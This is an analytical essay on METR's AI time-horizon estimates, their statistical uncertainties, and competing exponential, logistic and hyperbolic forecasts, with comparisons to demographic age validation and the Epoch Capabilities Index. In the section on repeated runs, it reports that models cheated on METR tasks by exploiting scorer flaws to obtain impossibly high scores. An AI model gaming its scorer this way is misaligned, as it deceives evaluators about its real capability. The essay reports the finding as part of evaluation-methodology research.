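Checking documents can expose a clerical error like the one in Carrie White's records, but it may miss a change of identity. Some researchers suspect that Calment died in 1934 and that her daughter took her place. Most scientists accept her recorded age, but Gavrilov and Gavrilova point out that officials would not have noticed such a switch, and that a DNA test could settle it. Until one is done, her long life is weaker evidence for a plateau than Rootzén and Zholud's calculation suggests.

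Exaggerated ages that escape validation usually make the hazard look flatter than it is. They therefore cast more doubt on the Italian finding of no significant rise than on the French finding of a 5% rise per year of age, which might be steeper if all the ages were correct. The French estimate could still be too high if the records miss people who died soon after turning 105.

Validation also makes the sample smaller. Cleaning the American file cut the number of people who reached 110 from 385 to 251. By the earlier power formula, this raises the standard error of the slope after 110 from 0.036 to 0.044, so even the usual Gompertz slope would be only two standard errors from zero. At 114, the file has 24 people before cleaning and 18 after, and further checking of the same records is unlikely to raise the number above 24.

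## METR's time horizons: how each point is estimated

A demographer can estimate a constant hazard by dividing deaths by person-years, but to estimate a model's time horizon, METR has to fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. The estimates for the newest models are the least certain, because those models already solve many of the longest tasks.

### From task results to a point

METR's first version of the measure, in March 2025, used 170 tasks. Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, uses 228 (METR, 2026). The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and take humans from about a second to more than 20 hours. The newsletter Understanding AI describes an eight-hour task in which the programmer has to write custom graphics-chip code for a trading program while preserving all of the program's functions.

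METR recruits professionals to do the tasks against the clock, usually with about four attempts at each, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent then attempts every task, typically six to eight times, and an automatic scorer marks each run as a success or a failure. To these results METR fits a logistic curve,

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed results most probable, giving less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of similar ones. The 80% horizon, where the curve predicts success four times in five, is h·(1/4)^(1/β).

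Suppose a model succeeds in 80% of its runs on 15-minute tasks and 20% of its runs on four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1 on the short tasks and 1 to 4 on the long ones. The odds fall 16-fold as task length rises 16-fold, so β is 1. The 80% horizon is 15 minutes, and the 50% horizon is one hour, halfway between the two task lengths on a logarithmic scale, even though the model never attempted a one-hour task.

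METR estimates the margin of error by resampling the task families, the tasks within them and the runs, refitting the curve to each new sample, and reporting the middle 95% of the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the fit does not use release dates. METR adds them only when it plots the points, so the method does not build in the exponential trend.

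### Near the longest tasks

In the example, the model mostly succeeded at one length and mostly failed at the other, so its horizon had to fall between them. A stronger model may succeed more than half the time even on the longest tasks, in which case METR has to extend the curve beyond them. The table applies the same formula to an imaginary suite with only one-hour and 16-hour tasks.

| Success on 1-hour tasks | Success on 16-hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
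|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 16 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 90% | 60% | 30 hours | 3.5 hours |
| 90% | 70% | 91 hours | 5.3 hours |
| 98% | 60% | 22 hours | 7.3 hours |

If the suite has ten 16-hour tasks, solving one more of them triples the 50% horizon, from 30 hours to 91. In the last row, the model gets better at one-hour tasks and no worse at long ones, yet its 50% horizon falls from 30 hours to 22, because the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

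METR's real intervals are also wide. Thomas Kwa of METR (2026) gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and reports having no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. That estimate used the first suite. The new suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14, but the next model was even further beyond the range the suite measures well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The model solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software engineering tasks that METR expected to take people more than eight hours.

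Each interval spans about three and a half doublings, which is more than a year of progress if horizons double every four months. Kwa notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks affects all models alike. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

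A horizon beyond the longest tasks resembles a censored lifespan. If a model solved every task, the results would show only that its horizon was longer than the suite could measure. METR would then have to write longer tasks, whereas demographers can wait for the survivors to die. A mortality study also has exact ages for everyone who died, but METR never observes a model's limit exactly. A success suggests that the limit is above a task's length and a failure suggests that it is below, so METR needs plenty of both to locate it.

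When METR's suite saturates, the curve still gives a horizon, but with an interval too wide to rule out a plateau or an acceleration. Saturation on an ordinary benchmark instead bunches the scores together, which looks like a plateau.

### How long the tasks really take people

The horizontal scale of METR's curve is also uncertain, because METR has no usable human times for 29% of the tasks and relies on an expert's estimate instead. Most of the long tasks are in this group.

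METR's Alexander Barry (2026) measured the noise in recorded task lengths by comparing repeated attempts at the same task, and by comparing experts' estimates with later timings. About 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and about 80% of the estimates fall within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are therefore likely to include many overestimates, for the same reason that the highest recorded ages include many exaggerated ones. Barry thinks this probably inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

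Another error works in the opposite direction, because METR leaves out people's failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. Someone who gives up after five hours has a censored completion time. Dropping such cases makes tasks look shorter than they are, just as ignoring truncation and censoring shortened the estimated remaining life of the oldest Italians. Kwa defends this choice by arguing that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failed attempts, which raised the horizons by 28 to 47%.

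The doubling time changed by less than 10% in each of ErnestScribbler's variations. If every task took twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon would double and the slope of the trend would stay the same. But an error that grows with task length would change the slope, by an amount that depends on the period. METR's tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, or 13 doublings, so a twofold error for the longest tasks makes little difference to the long-run trend.

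The same error matters a great deal over a single year. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of around 50 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released about a year later, had one of about 12 hours. That is 3.8 doublings, or one every 3.1 months. If the long tasks were half as long as METR estimated, there would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Kwa credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with warning that errors in the long tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler adds that if METR gave the harder tasks to better programmers, the recorded lengths of those tasks are too short, though this cannot be checked with the available data.

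### Repeated runs and false successes

Six runs of one task give much less information than single runs of six different tasks. For example, GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds on about a third, always fails on another third, and gets mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across all 26 models in their data. If runs were independent, about 60% of sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. METR allows for this dependence by resampling whole tasks and task families, which is one reason its intervals are so wide.

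In June 2025, METR reported that recent models had begun to cheat on its tasks to get impossibly high scores. A model might exploit a flaw in the scorer instead of doing the work. METR now uses language models, keywords and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several human reviewers decide whether to re-score them.

Undetected cheating can distort a time horizon much as a false age can distort a list of supercentenarians. It has little effect when it occurs on one of hundreds of short tasks, but a large effect on one of the few longest. In the imaginary suite above, cheating on one of the ten long tasks would raise the estimated horizon from 30 hours to 91. Counting every detected cheat as a failure can make the estimate too low, since the model might have solved the task honestly.

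### Changing the curve

Barry also tested how much the horizons change under other reasonable choices of statistical model. METR had recently corrected a mistake in its fitting procedure, a penalty that made every curve too shallow, and the correction had lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. Barry concentrated on Opus 4.6, the model whose horizon was closest to the length of the suite's longest tasks.

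| Analysis of Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected curve | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjusted for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for noise | 5 h 20 min |

The second row shows the oddity from the imaginary suite in real data. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and a logistic curve gives such failures almost no probability. Fitting them makes the curve shallower, which lengthens the 50% horizon. Using curves that allow for occasional failures on easy tasks cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to a factor of two.

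The result for private tasks depends on very few data points. About 15% of the tasks are public, and most models do about equally well when these are excluded. Opus 4.6's horizon falls by 40%, almost entirely because of four public machine-learning tasks on which it did much better than Opus 4.5. Anthropic, which makes both models, told METR that it had not trained on those tasks, and Barry suspects that the gap only shows how much a few tasks can matter.

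To adjust for noise in the task lengths, Barry added more, measured how the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to what the horizon would be with no noise. This method is rough. In Barry's simulations, adding about as much noise as was already there sometimes had no effect on the horizon and sometimes more than doubled it.

Nearly all of these changes lower the 50% horizon, though it stays inside METR's original interval. That interval already reflects the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which Barry considers the largest source of error. Barry also held out each task family in turn and predicted each model's results on it from its results on the others. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model predicted best, and several other curves did about as well as METR's. But the held-out tasks were no longer than the rest, so the test can't show which curve is right past 30 hours.

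### Failure at a constant rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that survival analysis could explain why success falls with task length. In his account, failure corresponds to death, and a task's length in human time corresponds to age. An agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute's worth of work, as it would if a task were a chain of steps and any error ruined the result. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then exp(−λt), where λ is the constant hazard. The same formula describes survival on a mortality plateau.

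In this model, the 50% horizon is a half-life, so an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks should succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. The model has only one parameter, so the half-life also determines every other horizon. For this agent, the 80% horizon should be 32% of the half-life, or 19 minutes, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth of it, or 52 seconds.

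The success curve for Opus 4.6 is much shallower than a constant hazard would produce. The model's 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which is a tenth of its 50% horizon, whereas a constant hazard would make it about a third. Barry fitted a more flexible survival curve, the Weibull, in which the chance of success is exp(−(λt)^k) and k = 1 gives Ord's constant hazard. The ratio of the two horizons implies a k of about 0.5, so the hazard per minute halves each time task length quadruples. After Barry's adjustment for noisy task lengths, k rises to about two thirds, so noise seems to explain only part of the departure from a constant hazard.

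Differences between tasks could explain the rest, as in the frailty argument. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, but some tasks have much higher hazards than others. At greater lengths, the successes come increasingly from the tasks with lower hazards, so the average hazard falls. If the hazards follow a gamma distribution with mean λ and relative variance s, the average chance of success is (1 + sλt)^(−1/s). With s = 1 that is 1/(1 + λt), which is exactly METR's logistic curve with β = 1. A shallow curve is therefore compatible with Ord's account of each individual task. GPT-5 always solves some tasks and never solves others of similar length, which suggests that tasks do differ a great deal.

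METR's data cannot show which curve is more accurate, because they record whether a run succeeded but not when it went wrong. The curves give very different horizons at high reliability. If both cross 50% at 12 hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes, while METR's fitted curve for Opus 4.6 gives about 20 seconds. Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than METR's whole suite contains.

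### Equal steps that are not equal

In fitting its curve, METR also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on all 228 tasks. They replaced the straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible rising curve that all 26 models share. Difficulty rose almost linearly over most of the range but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. A model that can do three-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute ones. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is much harder, though both are tenfold jumps and look the same size on METR's chart.

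In a held-out test, they divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted each group from the other four. Their predictions were more accurate than those of the single-slope logistic curve on all 12 measures. Much of the gain came from models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of these models' new horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

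An uneven scale can make a steady rise in ability look like a slowdown, because models' horizons would rise quickly through the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes and more slowly after it. METR's published points largely avoid this problem, somewhat by accident, because METR fits a straight line to the whole suite. As a result, its horizons almost exactly match Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of the models' underlying ability, once they rescale the two (R² = 0.996). The steady rise on METR's chart is good evidence of a steady rise in ability at these tasks, but the minutes on its axis are misleading in the flat range. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend itself.

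Nobody knows how quickly difficulty rises with task length beyond 30 hours. If it rises slowly, steady progress would look like an acceleration, and if it rises steeply, steady progress would look like a plateau. Cotra suggests that it may rise slowly because most projects that take months can be split into pieces that take a few weeks or less. An agent that reliably completed 80-hour tasks might then manage much longer projects with little further improvement, although Cotra doubts that such projects would split cleanly enough for this to work fully.

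### The November 2026 update

METR published an update with longer tasks (TH2) on 20 November 2026, in a post titled *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

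Forty hours is well inside the interval for Opus 4.6, so the old suite could hardly have distinguished the two models. The new result therefore adds evidence against a plateau at around 12 hours, but it is much weaker evidence of an acceleration. Doubling every 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year, compared with eightfold for doubling every four months, and errors in the lengths of long tasks could easily produce that difference. The lengths of the added tasks are estimates, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

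The update also covers work that a program cannot easily score. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. In another test, models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, so developers can readily use it when a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to use for choosing a research direction, where success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm.

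Kwa reports that earlier horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks. The 3.6-month doubling time describes progress on tasks with clear, checkable answers, and the rate could be quite different on tasks that depend more on judgment.

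## Exponential, S-curve or faster: rival fits to the time-horizon data

METR draws a straight line through its time horizons on a logarithmic scale, which amounts to forecasting exponential growth. Other researchers have fitted the same points with curves that level off at about three hours or go to infinity within a year or two. The data at the end of 2025 could hardly distinguish between some of these curves, but their forecasts for 2026 differed so much that a few imprecise new points have ruled out several of the curves.

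### A plateau at about three hours

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) makes the fullest case for a plateau. It fits a logistic curve to the time horizons of 15 frontier models from METR's first suite, ranging from GPT-2 (February 2019) to GPT-5.1 Codex Max (November 2025). The curve's midpoint, after which monthly gains shrink, falls on 6 June 2025. METR had also tried a logistic curve, but Ge and colleagues report that its midpoint was far in the future.

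Ge and colleagues also consider continued exponential growth plausible. They wanted to show that forecasts of it are fragile, and they accept that the data alone cannot rule out either curve. The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, *Position*, has a firmer subtitle, *AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, and repeats that the midpoint has passed.

Neither version gives a figure for the ceiling, but a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at its midpoint, which here falls in June 2025. OpenAI released o3 seven weeks before the midpoint, and xAI released Grok 4 five weeks after it. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists the two models' time horizons as 92 and 110 minutes. The curve must therefore pass through about 100 minutes at the midpoint, which puts the ceiling near 200 minutes.

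METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, published seven weeks before the date on the preprint, was already above that level, but its wide interval didn't exclude the ceiling. The February 2026 estimate for Opus 4.6 did exclude it, because the whole interval lay above five hours. Doubts about the longest tasks don't change this, since capping every task length at eight hours in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) lowered recent horizons by only 10 to 15%.

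### Minutes or logarithms

METR disagreed with Ge and colleagues about the midpoint partly because METR's fit stopped at March 2025, but the scale on which they measured error probably mattered more. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts the same whether a model's horizon is four minutes or four hours. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, which gives nearly all the weight to the longest horizons.

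GPT-4, for example, has a horizon of about four minutes. A curve that put it at zero would miss by four minutes, about the same error as missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by 3%. The three-parameter logistic fit therefore depends almost entirely on the six models released from December 2024 onwards. Ge and colleagues describe the rise over this period as linear, and a straight line in minutes looks like the middle of a logistic curve.

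Despite this close fit, the curve matches the earlier years poorly. A logistic curve with this ceiling and midpoint must have an early doubling time of two to three months to rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50 minutes in February 2025 to GPT-5's 137 minutes in August. Extended back to March 2023 at that pace, it gives GPT-4 a horizon of between one and 25 seconds.

On a logarithmic scale, a logistic curve begins as a straight line and can only bend downwards, while METR's points bend upwards around 2024. The best logistic fit on that scale therefore has its midpoint so far in the future that the curve is practically straight. That would explain METR's result. The logarithmic scale also suits the errors in the data better, because METR's uncertainty is roughly proportional to the horizon.

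Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their logistic curve and 340 for METR's exponential, which correspond to typical errors of 5 and 18 minutes. But they measured both curves' errors in minutes, and only the logistic curve was chosen to do well by that measure. They acknowledge that the comparison is unfair.

### A second rise from reasoning

Ge and colleagues also offer an explanation for why growth has looked exponential. In their account, the abilities of base models levelled off as further scaling became too expensive. Developers then trained models to reason step by step before answering, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, and this produced a second rise. The model is

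h = γ₁·b(d)·(1 + γ₂·r(d)),

where h is the horizon, d is the release date, b is base ability, r is reasoning ability (zero for models without reasoning), and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. If b and r are both logistic curves, the fitted midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. Progress then stops unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives.

The fit is weak evidence for this story. Its mean squared error is 204, far higher than the single logistic curve's. A version with exponential curves for b and r has an error of 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's plain exponential, even though it reduces to a plain exponential when γ₂ is close to zero. A more general model should never fit worse than its special case if both are fitted the same way. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to the results on individual tasks and METR's line to the horizons,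 so these errors reflect the fitting method as well as the shape of the curve.

They also prove that a product of several logistic curves with staggered midpoints grows exponentially at first and flattens after the last midpoint. But on a logarithmic scale each of those curves can only bend downwards, so the product's growth rate can only fall, and it cannot reproduce the faster growth since 2024. The model they fitted can, because its "1 +" allows reasoning to add a new rise on top of the base, but they leave the "1 +" out of their proof.

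Their model also allows for continued growth, since a third technology could take over when reasoning levels off. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of technology, each with its own S-curve. It accepts that every exponential eventually ends, but forecasters can't infer from this when one will end. Ge and colleagues agree that forecasters can judge whether another breakthrough is likely only from knowledge of the field, not from curve fitting.

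### Four curves with nearly equal scores

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reanalysed METR's task results with a Bayesian item response model. Moss estimated the AI models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend over time together, whereas METR estimates the time horizons first and then fits a line to them. Moss modelled a task's difficulty as rising with the logarithm of the time it takes people, plus a random amount, because tasks of the same length are not equally hard.

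Moss tried four trends in ability. Each equal step in ability multiplies the horizon by the same factor, so a linear trend in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. The table gives the average forecast dates for 50% horizons of one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures forecasts, and Moss associates it with an AI that automates coding.

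| Trend in ability | Effect on the horizon | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (2 parameters) | Grows exponentially | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic (3) | Grows ever faster | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law (3) | Speeds up or slows down, depending on the exponent | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
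| Saturating (4) | Levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

Moss compared the trends using a leave-one-out score, which measures how well a model predicts each observation from all the others. The four scores differed by at most about six points, which Moss treated as a tie. But like the AIC, this score doesn't measure how well a curve forecasts.

Unlike Ge and colleagues' logistic curve, the saturating trend limits ability, which corresponds to the logarithm of the horizon. It can steepen before it flattens, so it can follow the faster growth since 2024 and still level off later. The power law's fitted exponent favoured acceleration, and Moss concluded that the data do not support slowing growth under that model. But the saturating trend scored almost the same, so this result implies little about a later ceiling.

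Moss also fitted a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. The Bayesian analysis started from a prior, a range of dates considered plausible in advance, and updated it with METR's data. The updated range was practically the same as the prior, so the data contained almost no information about the date, and any forecast from this curve would have repeated the forecaster's own assumption.

All these intervals are too narrow, as Moss acknowledges, because the analysis treats the human task times as exact. Barry replied that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had times from people who had done them.

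The post also claimed that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. Moss distinguished a task of average difficulty for its length from a random task of that length. At 80% success, the horizon for a random task is much shorter, because very hard tasks lower the average success rate more than very easy ones raise it. Moss first thought that METR's method measured the average task, but withdrew that description after Kwa and Barry replied that the method comes closer to measuring a random one. Moss wrote in the summary that the choice between the two changes forecasts by no more than about a year, but under the linear trend, using the random task delays both dates in the post by 20 months.

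### METR's case for the straight line

Kwa's main objection was that Moss's analysis started with METR's newer data, although the record goes back to GPT-2 in 2019. Kwa guessed that the best fits over the whole record would be a straight line on the logarithmic scale and a power law that bends slightly upwards.

Moss then refitted all four trends to the combined data. Their scores were even closer than before, differing by at most about three points, so the longer record did not settle the question, though Kwa had expected it to. The data also bend visibly around the time of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in mid-2024, and none of the four smooth trends followed that bend well.

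METR gives two reasons on its website for rejecting a logistic curve. It has seen no sign that growth is slowing, and small changes in the data can greatly shift the ceiling of a logistic curve fitted only to its early part. This instability is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, including the one implied by Ge and colleagues' fit, but it isn't evidence that there is no ceiling.

METR's March 2025 paper also compared the exponential with linear growth and with a hyperbola, and found that the exponential fitted much better. Ge and colleagues report that the exponential had an R² of 0.98, meaning that it accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the horizon grew from seconds to hours over six years, and almost any steadily rising curve will account for most of such a large increase.

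### Where the line starts

The doubling time depends heavily on which models the forecaster includes. *METR Time Horizons* collects METR's estimates for several periods, and *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* gives the effect of the January 2026 change in task suite.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| All since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| Since 2023, first suite | 165 days | 4.6-fold |
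| Since 2023, revised suite | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 and 2025 | 4 months | 8-fold |
| 2025 only | 3 months | 16-fold |

Dropping the models from before 2024 shortens the estimated doubling time by about 40%, a far larger change than any in ErnestScribbler's robustness check. If the growth rate had been constant since 2019, starting the fit later would make the estimate noisier but would not consistently shorten it.

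The faster rate could reflect a single change in early 2024 or an acceleration that is still under way. The three-month doubling time for 2025 is weak evidence of continuing acceleration because it is based on very few models. With six frontier models over nine months and a scatter of half a doubling around the trend, the standard error of the growth rate is about 0.9 doublings a year. The 2025 estimate of four doublings a year is therefore about one standard error from the three a year estimated for 2024 and 2025 together.

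A line with a break does slightly better than a smooth curve. In *I didn't see any METR graph extrapolations so here*, it had a lower AIC than either a straight line or a quadratic curve on the logarithmic scale. Korenblit added a break to Moss's model and found that the break occurred in early 2024. The mixture of the broken and straight lines that predicted best gave the broken line 64% of the weight, which Korenblit called "a lean, not a clear win". Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tests for a similar break on several measures. Fitting a break to past data does not show when the trend will change again.

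The estimate also depends on the required success rate. According to tdo, the 80% horizon was 20 minutes for o3, 25 for GPT-5 and about 70 for Opus 4.6. From o3 to Opus 4.6, a period of about ten months, the 80% horizon doubled every five and a half months and the 50% horizon every three and a half. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* took the slower growth of the 80% horizon as a sign that progress had returned to its earlier pace after o3. The gap may be partly an artefact of METR's curve, since most of the alternatives Barry tried lowered recent 50% horizons and raised 80% ones.

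*METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, because developers could not keep scaling up reinforcement learning so quickly. No such slowdown had appeared in the 50% horizons by November 2026, when the reported doubling time was about 3.6 months.

### Curves that go to infinity

A hyperbola has the form h = A/(T − t)^q, where h is the time horizon, A is a constant, t is the date and T is the date when the horizon becomes infinite. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR* fitted this curve for several values of the exponent q. An infinite horizon here would mean only that AI can do any task a professional software engineer can.

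| q | Date of infinite horizon |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 |

The post at first reported that hyperbolas fitted better than an exponential, but the comparison had the same flaw as Ge and colleagues' error scores. It fitted the hyperbolas to the horizons and the exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, then compared the errors on the original scale. When both are fitted the same way, the exponential fits better on either scale.

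The first three dates have passed, and METR still reports finite horizons. Later dates are much harder to exclude. Each increase of one in q makes the date about 196 days later, and as q grows, the hyperbola approaches an exponential that doubles every 196 × ln 2 = 136 days, or four and a half months. Hyperbolas with distant dates therefore nearly match METR's recent trend until shortly before they go to infinity.

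*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes a different case for faster-than-exponential growth. It measures the task length up to which a model is as reliable as the people METR hired, instead of requiring a fixed 50% success rate. People fail long tasks more often, so the required success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the horizon rises more steeply. A model that matched people at every length would have an infinite horizon. Faster-than-exponential growth on this measure can come from the choice of standard as well as from faster progress.

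### Which curves the 2026 models exclude

The main evidence for ruling out curves is the 12-hour time horizon measured for Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and the roughly 40 hours reported for GPT-6 Astra that November. The exponential and linear forecasts below start from GPT-5's 137 minutes in August 2025.

| Curve | Forecast | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic curve in minutes | Never above about 3.3 hours | Excluded by Opus 4.6 |
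| Linear growth at the 2025 pace | 4 hours in February 2026 | Excluded by Opus 4.6 |
| Doubling every 7 months | 4 hours in February, 10 in November | Excluded by Opus 4.6 |
| Base and reasoning curves | Never above about 24 hours | Probably excluded by GPT-6 Astra |
| Hyperbolas with q up to 3 | Infinite by mid-November | Excluded |
| Doubling every 4 months | 6.5 hours in February, 31 in November | Still fits |

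The 24-hour limit for the base and reasoning curves is a rough estimate. Ge and colleagues report that this model's forecasts stay close to METR's original exponential until July 2026, which implies a horizon of about six hours in June. At that point reasoning ability should be at half its ceiling and base ability above half. Neither can more than double after that, so the horizon cannot quadruple to 24 hours.

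The accelerating curves also still fit the data, and a separate METR finding gives them some support. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 (interval roughly 1.3 to 3). A plateau far above the current level fits as well. By the earlier S-curve arithmetic, a logistic curve with a ceiling of 360 hours, fitted only to models since 2024, would today be only 0.17 of a doubling below an exponential.

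New models may be less useful for telling these curves apart than the models of early 2026 were. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It judged the advance to be roughly on trend, partly from evidence provided by Anthropic. A result without an upper limit can rule out a low ceiling but can't distinguish steady growth from acceleration. METR's longer suite should help for a while.

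Records of work inside AI companies suggest a slower trend. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons inferred from the same models' ECI scores. At 80% success, the inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. A constant gap would not change the doubling time, but Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months of data from one company are too few to show a plateau, but they give reason to doubt that a curve fitted to METR's tasks will also describe everyday research work.

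## Capability indices and the 2024 change of pace

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) draws on a wider range of tasks than METR's time horizons and also shows faster progress since 2024. However, its units depend on modelling assumptions, and part of the speed-up may reflect which company was in the lead.

### Joining benchmarks end to end

A benchmark measures progress well only while models score in its middle range. For example, four successive models might each be ten points more capable than the last, and two benchmarks about as steep as ARC-AGI might have difficulties of 120 and 140.

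| Model's capability | Score on the older benchmark | Score on the newer benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 50% | 2% |
| 130 | 88% | 12% |
| 140 | 98% | 50% |
| 150 | 99.8% | 88% |

Progress is equally fast throughout, but it seems to stop on the older benchmark and take off on the newer one. Epoch AI has only the scores, and it can infer capabilities from them because some models have scores on both benchmarks. The second model's odds of success are about 7 to 1 on the older benchmark and 1 to 7 on the newer one, which, given these slopes, means the newer benchmark is 20 points harder. Researchers can then compare a model scored only on the newer benchmark with one scored only on the older.

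The join is least reliable where the shared scores are close to 0% or 100%. On these benchmarks, a rise from 98% to 99% corresponds to 3.5 points of capability, compared with 0.2 points for a rise from 50% to 51%, and a few mislabelled questions could account for the larger change.

Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, a gain of 14 points multiplies the odds of success by about 17, and a gain of 6 points by about 3.4.

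Much of the early gain came in one jump, from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 142.7 for its o1 that December, a pace of 23 points a year. From o1 to GPT-5, eight months later, the pace was about 11 points a year. But the 90% interval for o1-mini's score runs from 133 to 138, and there are too few models here to tell whether progress slowed after that jump.

### Points of unequal size

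Whether the ECI rises in a straight line depends on how far apart its formula places the models. The logistic curve counts a rise from 50% to 73% on a benchmark as the same gain in capability as a rise from 88% to 95%. A different S-shaped curve might fit the scores about as well but space the models differently. The data limit the choice of curve only because Epoch AI assumes that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores can show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

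A change of units can also turn linear growth into exponential growth. Suppose a researcher replaces capability C with K = 2^(C/10) and difficulty D with L = 2^(D/10). The ECI formula becomes

expected score = 1 / (1 + (L/K)^β),

where β = 10α/ln 2. Every predicted score stays the same, but a gain of ten points a year is now a yearly doubling. This is METR's formula for the time horizon, with K as the horizon and L as the length of the task. A linear ECI and an exponential time horizon can therefore describe the same progress.

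*AI in 2025* reports that the ECI appears to be rising linearly and performance on the software tasks in METR's HCAST suite exponentially, while ADeLe may have slowed to linear growth since o1. The first two trends don't conflict, but whether the third conflicts with them depends on ADeLe's units.

Any smooth change of units multiplies the slopes just before and just after a given date by the same factor, so a sudden jump from 6 to 14 points a year remains a 2.3-fold change, whereas a gradual acceleration can disappear. The objection about units is therefore weaker against the evidence that something happened in 2024 than against any claim that progress has kept accelerating since.

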